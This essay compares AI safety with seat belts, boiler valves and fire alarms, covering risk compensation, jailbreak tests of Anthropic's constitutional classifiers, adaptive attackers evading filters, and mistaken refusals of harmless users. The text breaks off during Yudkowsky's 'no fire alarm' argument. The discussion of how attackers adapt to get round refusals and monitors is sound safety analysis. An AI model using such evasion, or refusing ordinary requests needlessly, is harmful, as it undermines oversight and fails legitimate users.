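# AI safety compared with seat belts, fire alarms, clinical trials and other safety practices

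## What the comparison with other safety practices claims

AI safety is the work of preventing harm from artificial intelligence, and its advocates often point to safety practices that other fields already have. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology on his site The Roots of Progress, made the comparison in his 2023 essay *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*. We shouldn't be against AI safety "done right", he wrote, "any more than we are against seat belts, fire alarms, or drug trials". He was addressing people who favour technology and take talk of AI danger mostly as a threat of heavy regulation.

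A reader can take at least three separate claims from that sentence:

- Measures of a known kind can reduce the risks of AI, as belts reduced the risks of driving.
- Someone can plan for failure and still expect AI to go well. Nobody infers from a seat belt that the driver expects to crash.
- Safety work is part of technological progress, in the way that the clinical trial was an advance in medicine.

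Someone can easily accept one of these claims and reject another. A researcher may think of safety work as progress of the best kind and still believe that nobody has found the measures that would make a very capable AI safe. Somebody else may trust the measures but fear what regulators will do with them. Crawford himself commits to less than his examples suggest. He writes in the future tense about the safety mechanisms that engineers will design for AI, and he asks technologists to come up with a plan, which implies that there isn't one yet. He also limits his claim to safety "done right". In the same essay he complains that concern for safety has stunted nuclear power and delayed lifesaving treatments, so he isn't defending everything done in the name of safety. Few people would reject his sentence with "done right" in it, so the disagreement becomes one about what counts as right.

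The claim about known kinds of safety measures depends more than the other two on AI resembling cars, buildings and drugs. This raises the question of how AI would have to resemble them for the claim to hold.

### How an argument from analogy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the usual form of an argument from analogy. A familiar case S is similar to a new case T in certain known respects, and S has some further feature Q, so T also has Q or something like it. Here S might be cars, T might be AI systems, and Q might be the fact that engineers can reduce the harm with protective equipment. The conclusion never follows with certainty. No one has found a general rule for telling good arguments of this form from bad ones, and counting similarities is not enough.

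Three old English and Scottish lawsuits, an example from the encyclopedia entry, show why. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The maker could have foreseen the harm, and the customer had no chance to examine the contents first. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair made a lift collapse. But a workman injured by a defective crane could not rely on the principle, because he had had the opportunity to examine the crane and knew about the defects. Although a lift looks more like a crane than a bottle of ginger beer, the court treated the lift case like the ginger beer case because the relation between maker, product and victim was the same.

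In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across two sets of things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. She also describes an experiment that suggests people are bad at choosing comparisons. Participants had to argue persuasively about a scenario with the same structure as a popular film they had seen. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of them drew on the film, compared with 30% when it didn't. A comparison may therefore come to mind because of a surface resemblance, so someone still has to check whether the relations match.

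The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed two tests for analogies in 1966 that suit safety practices well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the feature being carried over must be causally connected to the noticed similarities in the familiar case, and nothing essential to that causal connection may be known to fail in the new case. The entry describes the demand for causes as a little too strict for science in general. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin correctly predicted that pointed rods would attract lightning. He had no causal account, only a list of twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory.

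Franklin only asked for the experiment, though. Showing by analogy that an idea deserves a trial is different from showing that it will probably work. The claim that known kinds of measure can reduce AI risk is easy to defend if it means that the measures are worth trying. If it means that they will work about as well as they did in cars and hospitals, then the causes of their success there have to be present in AI as well.

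### Four conditions and a boiler valve

Steam boilers are a good place to look for those causes, partly because the hazard is simple. Fire heats water in a closed vessel, and the boiler bursts if the pressure rises past what the shell can withstand. A safety valve is a plug that a weight or spring holds shut. At a set pressure, the steam lifts the plug and escapes, and the pressure drops.

A *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to harm, such as excess pressure in a boiler. *Risk* is the probability of a harm taken together with its size. The same boiler poses a small risk in an empty field and a large one beneath a crowded workshop. A *safeguard* is a measure that prevents or limits harm from a system in use, such as the boiler's safety valve. An *irreversible failure* is one after which no correction is possible. Deaths from a burst boiler can't be undone, but the failure isn't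 irreversible in this sense, because other engineers survive and can build the next boiler differently.

The valve owes its success to four conditions:

1. The hazard is known.
2. The protection can be measured.
3. The thing tested is the thing used.
4. A failure can be survived and corrected.

Engineers can specify a boiler's dangerous state in advance as a single number, the steam pressure. They can test a safety valve on a bench by raising the pressure until it lifts. On the boiler, the valve will lift at the same pressure whether or not an inspector is watching, unless scale jams it or an operator hangs extra weight on the lever to get more steam. Because of these exceptions, a bench test does not replace inspection in service. Engineers can also use past failures to correct later practice. Edward Bindon Marten, the chief engineer of a boiler inspection and insurance company in the English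 Midlands, published brief abstracts of many explosions in his 1872 *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, for readers interested in working boilers safely. Such records are useful only if there will be more boilers.

To apply the conditions to another practice, one asks which of them the practice relied on in its own field and whether those also hold for AI. Differences the practice never relied on, such as boilers being iron and AI models being software, don't matter. If a condition the practice relied on fails for AI, the comparison no longer supports the prediction that the measure will work. The measure could still work, because something else might serve the same purpose as the missing condition. The four conditions also differ in importance from one practice to another. Accident investigation depends most on failures being survivable, while a drug trial depends on the pill tested being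 the same as the pill sold.

Boilers have been used for this kind of comparison before. In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (1994) compared the two technologies when computers were taking over the control of dangerous machinery. She pointed out that technological innovation had brought new risks long before computers. IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted the article in 2021, so product-safety engineers evidently still found it useful.

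### The work on the AI side

AI safety work in 2026 includes training models to refuse dangerous requests and stay within their instructions. Developers and outside testers run *evaluations*, structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Filters screen a model's inputs and outputs, and monitors track models that act on their own, for example by running code. Other researchers study a model's internals to try to work out why it produces what it does. Companies publish policies on what they will do if a model shows certain dangerous abilities, and governments write rules on testing and incident reporting. The field also draws people from well outside computer science. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, lists the economist Daron Acemoglu and the safety engineer John McDermid among its authors.

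Much of this work concerns *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some researchers reserve the term for models that could pose a severe risk to public safety. The first definition has the advantage of leaving open whether these models are dangerous, which is in dispute.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed the literature to find out how close AI safety research is to older safety engineering. They searched two citation databases, followed references from 11 influential papers, and narrowed about 2,800 results to 383. They conclude that AI safety research is a natural extension of technological safety in general, and they sort the papers by the type of risk each one addresses. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, meaning models that go wrong when their input data are corrupted or unusual. An aircraft reliability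 engineer would recognise that problem. The smallest group deals with undesirable behaviour of the system itself, including whether an AI system would let people correct it.

So the continuity is best documented for the most familiar hazards. The search also closed on 1 November 2023 and covered mainly peer-reviewed work, so it leaves out much of what AI companies have since written about frontier models. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both limits. Their count is still good evidence that AI has many ordinary hazards. Crawford relies on the same idea when he asks readers to imagine AI running cars, power plants and financial markets, where simple bugs could cause disasters even if AI systems have no unusual goals.

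### What reviewers of AI analogies have found

Many people think about AI through comparisons. *From tools to thieves* (2025) draws on metaphors that more than 12,000 Americans supplied between May 2023 and August 2024. Specialists use comparisons too. In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas (2023) collected 55 analogies from expert, policy and public debate and sorted them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has. They include "brain", "stochastic parrot", "nuclear weapons", "the new electricity" and even "frontier model", a metaphor that suggests a wild place with few rules.

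Maas argues that such comparisons influence policy at five stages: which inventions attract engineers and money, which academic fields study the effects, which problems reach the political agenda, how policymakers frame them, and how legislators and courts respond. He is careful about the size of the effect. In a 2011 experiment, most people recommended policing and punishment whether they had read about crime as a "beast" or as a "virus". The majority was smaller in the "virus" group, which put more emphasis on measures like those used in public health.

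Two of his examples bear directly on Crawford's list. The first is treating AI as a product, which suggests that product-safety law will fit it. That law may miss risks that arise while a developer is still building the system, and comparisons with seat belts and drug approvals may miss them too, because both concern finished products. The second example is about publication. In computer security, disclosing a flaw has traditionally helped the defenders, because they can patch it. Researchers who disclose a harmful use of AI may be exposing a weakness in society, which can be slow or impossible to patch, so the reason openness was safe in computer security may not apply, even though the two cases look much alike.

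Maas would keep analogies, but he wants people to ask which features a comparison highlights, which it hides, what other comparisons were available, and what each would mean for regulation. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, is more critical of analogies. It argues that modern deep learning is fundamentally new, and that articles that explain it away as just like something older will mislead the public. This seems right as an objection to claims of overall likeness. It has less force against a narrow question, such as whether anyone can measure how often a filter fails, because a boiler and a chatbot need not be alike for that question to have an answer. The post's further objection, that we don't understand AI well enough to draw confident analogies, is harder to answer. If nobody can list the ways a system might cause harm, the comparison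 does not meet the condition that the hazard is known.

The most thorough study of a single comparison is political scientist Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). She searched citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that draws lessons for AI from nuclear history, and selected 43 texts. She excluded texts that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, and texts that made no recommendations. These exclusions favour writers who already thought the comparison worth pursuing, so her conclusion that it is useful deserves somewhat less weight. Some of the sharpest criticism she cites appeared in newspapers and magazines, which her search did not target.

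The 43 texts fall into four groups: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz finds the analogy weakest where people use it as a blueprint. Many authors discuss an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, but most of them stress the differences. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, AI changes faster than institutions do, private companies lead its development, and no event has produced agreement about the danger as Hiroshima did. Some authors therefore propose controlling the specialised chips used to train large models, as the nearest thing to fissile material. Like fissile material, chips are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain, but they give off no detectable radiation,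 and controlling them may no longer help much once somebody releases a trained model. One author in the review is more hopeful, arguing that inspectors could reduce the problem to a level they have handled in nuclear arms control if they concentrate on hardware and prepare early.

Hatz finds the analogy useful mostly for other purposes. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing rivalry between states. It makes drastic proposals possible to discuss, because statesmen once seriously considered international control of atomic energy. It also provides warnings, such as one from the philosopher Toby Ord, who looked at how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security and concluded that AI developers cannot put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will keep their rivals far behind.

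Hatz rightly notes that none of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely similar. A warning can still be valid when the cases differ greatly, and so, probably, can the claims that planning for failure suits an optimist and that safety is part of progress. But none of these uses shows that a protective measure will work, and a comparison between such different cases can't justify a prediction that some measure will cut the risk of AI.

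The domestic group comes closest to Crawford's examples, since its authors look at nuclear power stations, civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance. Hatz describes this group as relatively new and quite optimistic. Its authors recommend that developers show in advance that certain risks stay below a fixed threshold, and that companies report accidents and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). They also tend to say that the rules need adapting to fit AI, partly because the models are opaque and there is no agreed definition of a safe model.

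## Seat belts and the safeguards built into AI products

Seat belts come first in Crawford's list, and they meet the four conditions about as well as a boiler valve does. Engineers know what a crash does to a body, researchers can count deaths, the belts tested are the same as the belts in cars, and other people can still change the design after a fatal crash. Researchers have also studied belts statistically for half a century. One famous argument from that work is that safety devices save nobody because drivers respond by taking more risks. That argument has mostly failed on ordinary roads, but it is stronger where people compete, as AI companies do.

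### What a belt does in a crash

When a car hits a wall, its front crumples and the cabin slows down over about half a metre. An unbelted driver keeps moving at the old speed until the steering wheel or windscreen stops him within a few centimetres. Stopping from speed v over a distance d takes a deceleration of v²/2d. From 50 km/h, that is about 16 times the acceleration of gravity over 60 centimetres, but nearly 200 times over 5 centimetres. The belt ties the driver to the cabin, so he stops over the longer distance, and it puts the load on his pelvis and ribs. It also keeps him in the car. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), 1% of occupants reported to be using restraints in American fatal crashes in 2010 were thrown completely out of the vehicle, compared with 32% of the unrestrained.

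NHTSA estimates that a seat belt lowers a front-seat occupant's risk of death by 45% in a car and 60% in a light truck. Raw death counts make belts look far more effective. The National Safety Council puts American belt use at 91.2% in 2024, yet unrestrained people still account for 48.4% of occupant deaths, which makes their death rate roughly ten times that of belt wearers. A 45% reduction in risk would explain a ratio of only 1.8. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the kinds of driving and crashes that are common among people who don't buckle up.

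*The Effectiveness of Safety Belts in Preventing Fatalities* separates the effect of the belt from differences between drivers by comparing two people in the same car, a method called double-pair comparison. Suppose that, in cars with an unbelted passenger, 100 unbelted drivers die for every 100 passengers who die, but only 55 belted drivers do. The passengers' deaths indicate how severe each group's crashes were, so the belt must have cut the driver's risk by 45%. The study averaged 46 such estimates, which varied the second person's age, seat and belt use.

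The method works only if the records correctly show who wore a belt. NHTSA first published the 45% figure in 1984, and shortly after 1985 double-pair comparison began to give inflated results. The agency explains that crash records overstate belt use, because survivors can tell a police officer that they were wearing a belt, especially where the law fines them for not wearing one, and the dead can't. Researchers in Melbourne had already found this problem. McLean (1973), in *Compulsory Wearing of Seat Belts*, a collection of Australian reports, describes a check of 60 injured or dead people recorded as belted. The investigator found reasonable evidence of a belt in only 36 cases, and five of the 60 had been in vehicles without belts.

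NHTSA corrected for over-reported belt use by comparing belt use among people killed in certain types of crash with belt use that observers counted on the road, and again got 45%. Data from crash recorders in cars later confirmed the over-reporting, but there were too few cases for a new estimate. The 45% therefore holds up well as the reduction in one person's risk of death in a crash that could kill. A law requiring belts will reduce national deaths by much less, because some people already wear them and others never will.

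### From the first belt to the first fine

Wright (2010) reports in *Buckled to the history of seatbelts* that the first car with three-point belts, a Volvo, reached a dealer in Kristianstad, Sweden, on 13 August 1959. Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin designed the belt. According to Carsales, the company patented the design but let other manufacturers use it.

In 1965 the American lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused manufacturers of selling cars they could have made safer. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president apologised before a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that September, seven years after Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists federal requirements of the period, including belts for all occupants,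 padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb energy.

But people didn't wear the belts. One report collected by McLean mentions a $51 million American advertising campaign in 1968 that failed to raise the wearing rate. In the Australian state of Victoria, only about 10% of drivers in accidents in 1967 were wearing a belt. The state parliament set up a road safety committee that year, and in September 1969 the committee recommended making belt wearing compulsory because it had given up on education. The committee had some evidence from the Snowy Mountains hydroelectric project, where the employer had made belts compulsory in a fleet of 600 to 700 vehicles. Over several years up to 1967, the fleet recorded no deaths and one serious injury among people wearing belts.

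The surgeons' college and the state's motoring club supported making it compulsory to wear seat belts, but Joubert, in *Development and effects of seat belt laws in Australia*, recalls "much opposition" to the proposal and spends most of his account on how it was overcome. The government announced the law in November 1970 and brought it into force on 22 December, with a fine of $20. No heavily motorised place had such a law earlier, though Malawi may have. Opposition among drivers seems to have faded quickly. Of 884 drivers stopped by interviewers in late 1971, about three quarters agreed with the law, and 76 said that wearing a belt should be an individual choice.

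Victoria's road deaths fell 13%, from 1,061 in 1970 to 923 in 1971, according to the Transport Accident Commission's *40 years of seatbelts saving lives in Victoria* (2010). The drop alone doesn't prove much, since J. C. Lane, a sceptical correspondent, pointed out in a medical journal in July 1971 that deaths had fallen by 30% in South Australia, which had no seat belt law. A better test compares Victoria with the rest of Australia over the first nine months of 1971, when only Victoria had such a law. Deaths of vehicle occupants fell by 17.7% in Victoria, from 564 to 464, and rose by 0.2% elsewhere. Where belts were available, wearing rates had risen from about 25% to 75% in Melbourne and 64% in the country. Lane and a colleague later found a significant reduction in the city, though not in rural areas.

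The law didn't apply to passengers under eight, so they provide a further check. *Reduction in road fatalities and injuries after legislation* (1979) found that the gains for other occupants lasted through 1977, but that these children, who mostly still travelled without belts, saw no such gains. This difference is hard to explain by better roads or more careful driving.

The United States took much longer to require seat belt use. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) dates the first state law to December 1984, in New York, 25 years after the first Volvo with three-point belts and 18 years after the federal act. *Fatality Reduction by Automatic Occupant Protection in the United States* (Kahane, 1994) describes a federal rule from July 1984 that pushed states to pass belt laws and required air bags or automatic belts to be phased in.

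### Whether protected drivers take more risks

*Risk compensation* means taking more risk because one is better protected. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that it had cancelled out the benefit of the American car safety rules of the 1960s. In his account, people drove less carefully because their cars protected them better in a crash. The rules therefore saved some occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths, and total deaths did not fall.

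If a seat belt cuts wearers' deaths per crash by 45%, belted drivers would have to crash about 82% more often to lose the whole benefit (1/0.55 ≈ 1.82). If they crashed 10% more often, about 40% fewer of them would still die than without belts. Pedestrians, however, would face 10% more crashes and get no protection from the belt.

Pedestrian deaths are therefore a good test for risk compensation. Cohen and Einav compared deaths inside and outside cars in all American states from 1983 to 1997. People buckle up more when driving is dangerous, so high belt use can coincide with high deaths even if belts cause none of them. This had misled earlier researchers, so Cohen and Einav used only the changes in belt use that followed from new laws. They found that belts clearly reduced deaths among car occupants and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among people outside cars.

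The benefit was also smaller than the government thought. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with an official estimate of 5,536.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5% to 9% fewer occupant deaths. Deaths outside the car did not change in most versions of the analysis, but they rose in a few, for example when the researchers weighted states by population, so a small amount of risk compensation remains possible. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also found some compensation, but the engineering benefit was much larger.

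Racing is different from everyday driving. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examined Formula One and estimated that the safety changes of 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged, on average, because drivers became more reckless as the cars became safer. The study covers only one sport over eleven seasons, so the evidence is limited. But the explanation is plausible, since braking later may win a race, while it saves a commuter only a few seconds.

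### Refusals, filters and monitors

AI developers use several kinds of safeguard at once. *Refusal training* makes a model more likely to decline dangerous requests and to help with harmless ones. A *classifier* is a separate model that filters requests or answers. An input classifier estimates how likely a request is to seek forbidden help, and blocks the request if the estimate passes a threshold. An output classifier does the same with the answer, and can cut it off partway through. *Monitoring* covers longer stretches of activity, such as a customer's requests over several weeks, and lets staff close an account or stop the model.

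Most safeguards built into AI products are closer to brakes than to seat belts, because they are meant to prevent harmful events. The closest equivalent to a seat belt is probably a limit on what a model can access, so that a mistake does less damage.

In early 2025 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published a test of its "constitutional classifiers", which screen both requests and answers. It tried 10,000 machine-written prompts designed to get dangerous help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals in a sample of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and running the system took 23.7% more computing power. These are Anthropic's own figures, for a model it has long since replaced.

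If the 0.38 points are real, they amount to 3,800 extra refusals per million requests. If ten of those million requests are dangerous, nearly all the extra refusals fall on people who meant no harm, even though the filter is accurate in percentage terms. Lowering the threshold would catch more dangerous requests but also refuse more students and nurses. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same tension in training, where making an assistant more harmless may make it less helpful.

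*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends measuring such trade-offs in a setting as close as possible to real use. Anthropic's test did this for the drawback, since the refusals came from real traffic, but could do so only partly for the benefit, since the attempts came from Anthropic rather than from people with their own plans.

### Attackers who adapt and strangers who need protection

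By the calculation used for seat belts, attempts would have to rise almost twentyfold (86 divided by 4.4) before as many succeeded as without the filter, compared with a factor of 1.82 for crashes. The calculation assumes that new attempts resemble the old ones. This is a fair assumption about crashes, which don't adapt to seat belts, and NHTSA still uses an estimate from 1984. But someone who wants dangerous help from a model can notice what fails and try something else, so a filter's success rate describes the attempts in the test and may go out of date as soon as people start trying to get round it.

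*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites a 2023 theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues that reducing a model's bad behaviour without removing it completely "is not safe against adversarial prompting attacks". As long as the behaviour remains possible, a determined person can look for a way to bring it out. Partial protection is still useful because many people give up when something is difficult, and monitors can notice repeated attempts. But a developer can't quote 4.4% as the risk from a skilled attacker as NHTSA quotes 45% for a driver.

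Belts and AI safeguards also tend to protect different people. A belt mainly protects its wearer, yet about three quarters of people in Victoria, Australia, left theirs off until the law changed. Belts also protect others in the car. *Seat belts*, from the American insurers' road safety institute (IIHS), reports that an unbelted passenger behind a belted driver raises the driver's risk of death in a frontal crash by 137%.

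Many AI safeguards give the customer almost no benefit. A filter that blocks help with weapons protects people who may never have used the product, while the customer puts up with mistaken refusals and the developer pays for the computing. Customers are therefore unlikely to demand such safeguards, and a company that weakens them may lose no sales. Some other safeguards do protect the user, such as a check that stops a model from deleting that user's files.

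One remedy is to make companies pay for harm to others. A 2026 commentary on the blog decadeseven compares an AI company's decisions about its safeguards with a carmaker's decisions about brakes and airbags. Under its proposal, a company would be liable if it could have foreseen the harm and reduced the risk with a reasonable design or warning. It also notes that American courts haven't settled whether every AI system counts as a product for this purpose.

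### When a safety gain turns into performance

A 2022 working paper by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe presents a formal model of whether AI companies respond to better protection like commuters or like racing drivers. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the model and presents an interactive version that the group built with Trager.

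In the model, companies compete to build a powerful technology, and each chooses how safe and how capable to make its system. Each level of safety limits how capable the system can be. Then someone discovers a way to make systems safer without making them less capable, and shares it with everyone. A company can now make its system safer and keep it equally capable, or it can accept the old level of risk and build a more capable system, which would help it beat its rivals. If its rivals build more capable systems, a cautious company falls behind unless it does the same. Competition can therefore cancel the entire safety gain, leaving the systems that reach the market as risky as before the discovery.

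A related model gives the trade-off a formula. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), write safety as

s = A · X^α · p^(−θ)

Here X is what the company spends on safety, α determines how much that spending achieves, p is performance, A is how good the available safety methods are, and θ determines how quickly safety falls as performance rises. If a discovery raises A by 20%, the system is 20% safer at the same performance and spending. If θ is 0.5, the company can then raise performance by 44% (1.2² = 1.44) before safety returns to its original level. If θ is 2, it can raise performance by only about 10%. These percentages correspond to the 82% figure for belts, but they rest on illustrative values of θ, whereas researchers have measured the effect of a belt.

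In the model by Trager and his co-authors, companies can completely offset a safety improvement when they still have room to raise performance and a strong reason to do it. They can't offset it once they reach what the model calls the performance boundary, where any further increase in performance is prohibitively expensive. There, a safety improvement always reduces risk, because companies can't trade it for more performance. A series of small improvements may therefore achieve nothing at first, since total safety starts to rise only once safety is so cheap that the companies reach the boundary.

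Safety research may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already at the boundary, while companies that had been holding back for safety have room to speed up. In one version of the model, a discovery even makes the world more dangerous than before, but this requires two restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice.

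The model shows that a full offset is possible, but nobody has shown that one has happened in AI. The model treats the boundary as fixed, although AI developers keep moving it with more computing power and better methods. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that some compensation would occur if safety discoveries helped to move the boundary. A company has less reason to trade safety away when its customers want it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. That restraint is mostly missing for protection that benefits strangers. Modeling Cooperation also lists harm to outsiders and the absence of regulation among the factors that worsen risk compensation.

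If the model is right, an enforced limit on performance, such as a speed limit on the roads, should work like a boundary and let safety improvements have their full effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models something similar over time. At full speed, each lab puts half of its computing power into making AI models more capable and 5% into safety. If the labs pause capability research, safety research can continue, and its discoveries lower the danger at every later level of capability.

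### Red flags and speed limits

People also use the history of speed limits in political arguments about AI. The investor Marc Andreessen, who sits on the board of Meta, has compared resistance to AI with Britain's nineteenth-century "red flag" laws, which required a man with a red flag to walk in front of a motor vehicle. The comparison implies that frightened legislators can hold back a useful machine for decades and protect hardly anyone.

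In November 2026, the economist John Quiggin replied on the blog Crooked Timber that the laws were a response to steam traction engines, which people feared would scare horses. Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1878, before Karl Benz built his first petrol car, and repealed the rest in 1896, when England had at most a few dozen cars. This corrects the legend but doesn't refute Andreessen's point. Until 1896 the law still required someone to walk ahead and limited vehicles to four miles an hour, which may be one reason there were so few cars.

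Quiggin's account of what came later is more damaging. Drivers largely ignored the speed limits that replaced the old rules, and Britain abolished them in 1931. In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70% of them pedestrians and cyclists, in a country where barely one household in ten owned a car. Parliament introduced a limit of 30 miles an hour in built-up areas in 1935, and this time police enforced it with unmarked cars and more than 75,000 fines in the first full year. Deaths fell by over 10% in the first year. A one-year drop with no comparison region calls for the caution that Lane showed in Victoria, but the wider pattern supports Quiggin, since Britain now has fewer than 2,000 road deaths a year with far more traffic. He concludes that societies can reduce the dangers of AI and keep most of its benefits, and that they should listen especially to people harmed by technologies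 they didn't choose.

In an opinion piece for RealClearMarkets, Jon Decker uses the seat belt to argue against regulating AI. He says no government could have imagined the three-point belt, which a Volvo engineer invented half a century after the Model T, and he expects trial and error to produce AI's equivalent if regulators stay out of the way. Decker is right about who invented the belt. But eleven years later, when the patent was open to everyone and most Melbourne cars had belts, only about a quarter of the people who had one wore it, and it took a $20 fine to get more of them to do so.

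Both sides are describing cars, a technology that allowed time to correct mistakes. Britain could abolish its speed limits in 1931, count the road deaths in 1934 and bring a limit back in 1935.

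## Fire alarms and the problem of knowing when to act

When Parliament brought back the speed limit, it could use the previous year's road deaths as evidence. Fire alarms, the second item in Crawford's list, have to get people out before anyone dies, so people who hear one must act on a warning that may be false. In AI, the same difficulty leads to an argument about how anyone would know that the danger is close enough to justify slowing down, and whether other people would agree.

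A fire alarm can detect smoke that people haven't noticed, for example because they are asleep. It may also change what the people in a room believe about each other. Someone who smells smoke doesn't know whether the others smell it too, or whether they would think her silly for leaving. Once a siren goes off, everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone else knows, and so on, which game theorists call *common knowledge*. She can then leave without embarrassment.

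The argument about AI is mostly about embarrassment and agreement. But detection is also difficult, because most alarms are false.

### Why people should leave when the alarm is probably false

Suppose there is a fire on one occasion in 1,000, and a detector catches 99% of fires but also goes off on 1% of the occasions without one. Over 100,000 occasions, it will catch 99 of the 100 fires and give 999 false alarms on the other 99,900 occasions. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are real, even though the detector is very accurate, because fires are so rare.

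It doesn't follow that people should stay at their desks. Leaving has a cost C whether or not there is a fire, and avoids a loss L if there is one. If p is the probability of fire, leaving is right when p × L is greater than C, or

p > C / L

Suppose an evacuation costs a firm $10,000 in lost work and would avoid a $1 million loss in a real fire. The firm should then evacuate whenever the probability of fire is above 1%. The probability is 0.1% before the alarm, so people should keep working. It rises to 9% after the alarm, so they should leave, even though there is probably no fire.

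The same figures explain why people get tired of alarms. A firm that evacuates every time will do so needlessly about ten times for each real fire. A detector that caught every fire would hardly improve this ratio, but one with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would be right in about half of its alarms.

Nobody can fill in these numbers for AI as they can for fires, because fire services have records of a great many fires, but there is no record of how often AI systems with a given ability cause a catastrophe. Estimates of p therefore rest on judgement, and people's judgements differ widely.

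L is also harder to estimate, because it stands for the loss that acting would avoid. A person who walks out of a burning building is safe whatever her colleagues do, but a company that stops training new models is still exposed to the ones its rivals build. If its pause removes only a tenth of the danger, the probability that would justify the pause is ten times higher than if it removed all of it. So a company could consistently believe that everyone should stop and that it shouldn't stop alone.

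### The smoke experiment

The best-known evidence on embarrassment comes from *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968). The experimenters blew artificial smoke through a vent into a small room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Of those who sat with two confederates told to seem unconcerned, 10% did. The experimenters also tested eight groups of three real participants. Somebody reported the smoke in three of these groups (38%), but nobody did in the other five, even when the smoke made them cough.

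The result for the groups is worse than it looks, because any of the three members could have reported the smoke. If each had been as likely to report it as a person alone, all three would have kept quiet only 1.6% of the time (0.25³), and about 98% of groups would have reported it. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap between 98% and 38% is much too large for chance to explain.

Students who had stayed put told the experimenters afterwards that they had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, not a sign of fire. Two suggested it was a "truth gas" that would make people answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the others in the room. The usual explanation for their inaction is *pluralistic ignorance*, in which people misjudge what the rest of a group thinks. Each person is uneasy but tries to look calm, and takes the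 others' calm faces as a sign that they aren't worried.

That account leaves open whether people are hiding their fear or have stopped feeling it. Latané and Darley leaned towards the second, that people who see others relaxed don't interpret the smoke as dangerous. The remedy depends on which is right, because people who are hiding their fear need an excuse to leave, while those who have talked themselves out of it need better evidence.

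Later studies have narrowed the finding. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment by Peter Fischer and colleagues in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those with company. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%, so company made almost no difference. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis finding that the presence of others does not reduce helping in violent or dangerous emergencies and may increase it. It also cites a study of security-camera footage from three countries, in which somebody stepped in during nine out of ten public incidents.

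How well people can communicate seems to matter too. In the smoke room, people could see each other hesitate. The psychologist Daniel Stalder corrected a miscalculation in an older review and found that when bystanders couldn't communicate freely, a victim was more likely to get help from a group than from one person.

Most of these later studies are about helping a stranger, which differs somewhat from saving oneself, but they suggest that groups do badly mainly when the danger is ambiguous and people can see each other doing nothing. So it matters a lot whether the danger from AI will ever become clear.

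### Yudkowsky's argument that no alarm will come

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that there is no fire alarm for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. He was answering people who thought AGI was too far away for useful safety work. He said that anyone who puts the work off is in effect waiting for a later event that will show everybody it is time to begin, and he expected no such event before AGI itself.

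He first argues that people shouldn't wait just because a threat is far off. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if astronomers spotted an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Someone with a good reason to start later would have a schedule of what to do and when, so someone without one is probably procrastinating.

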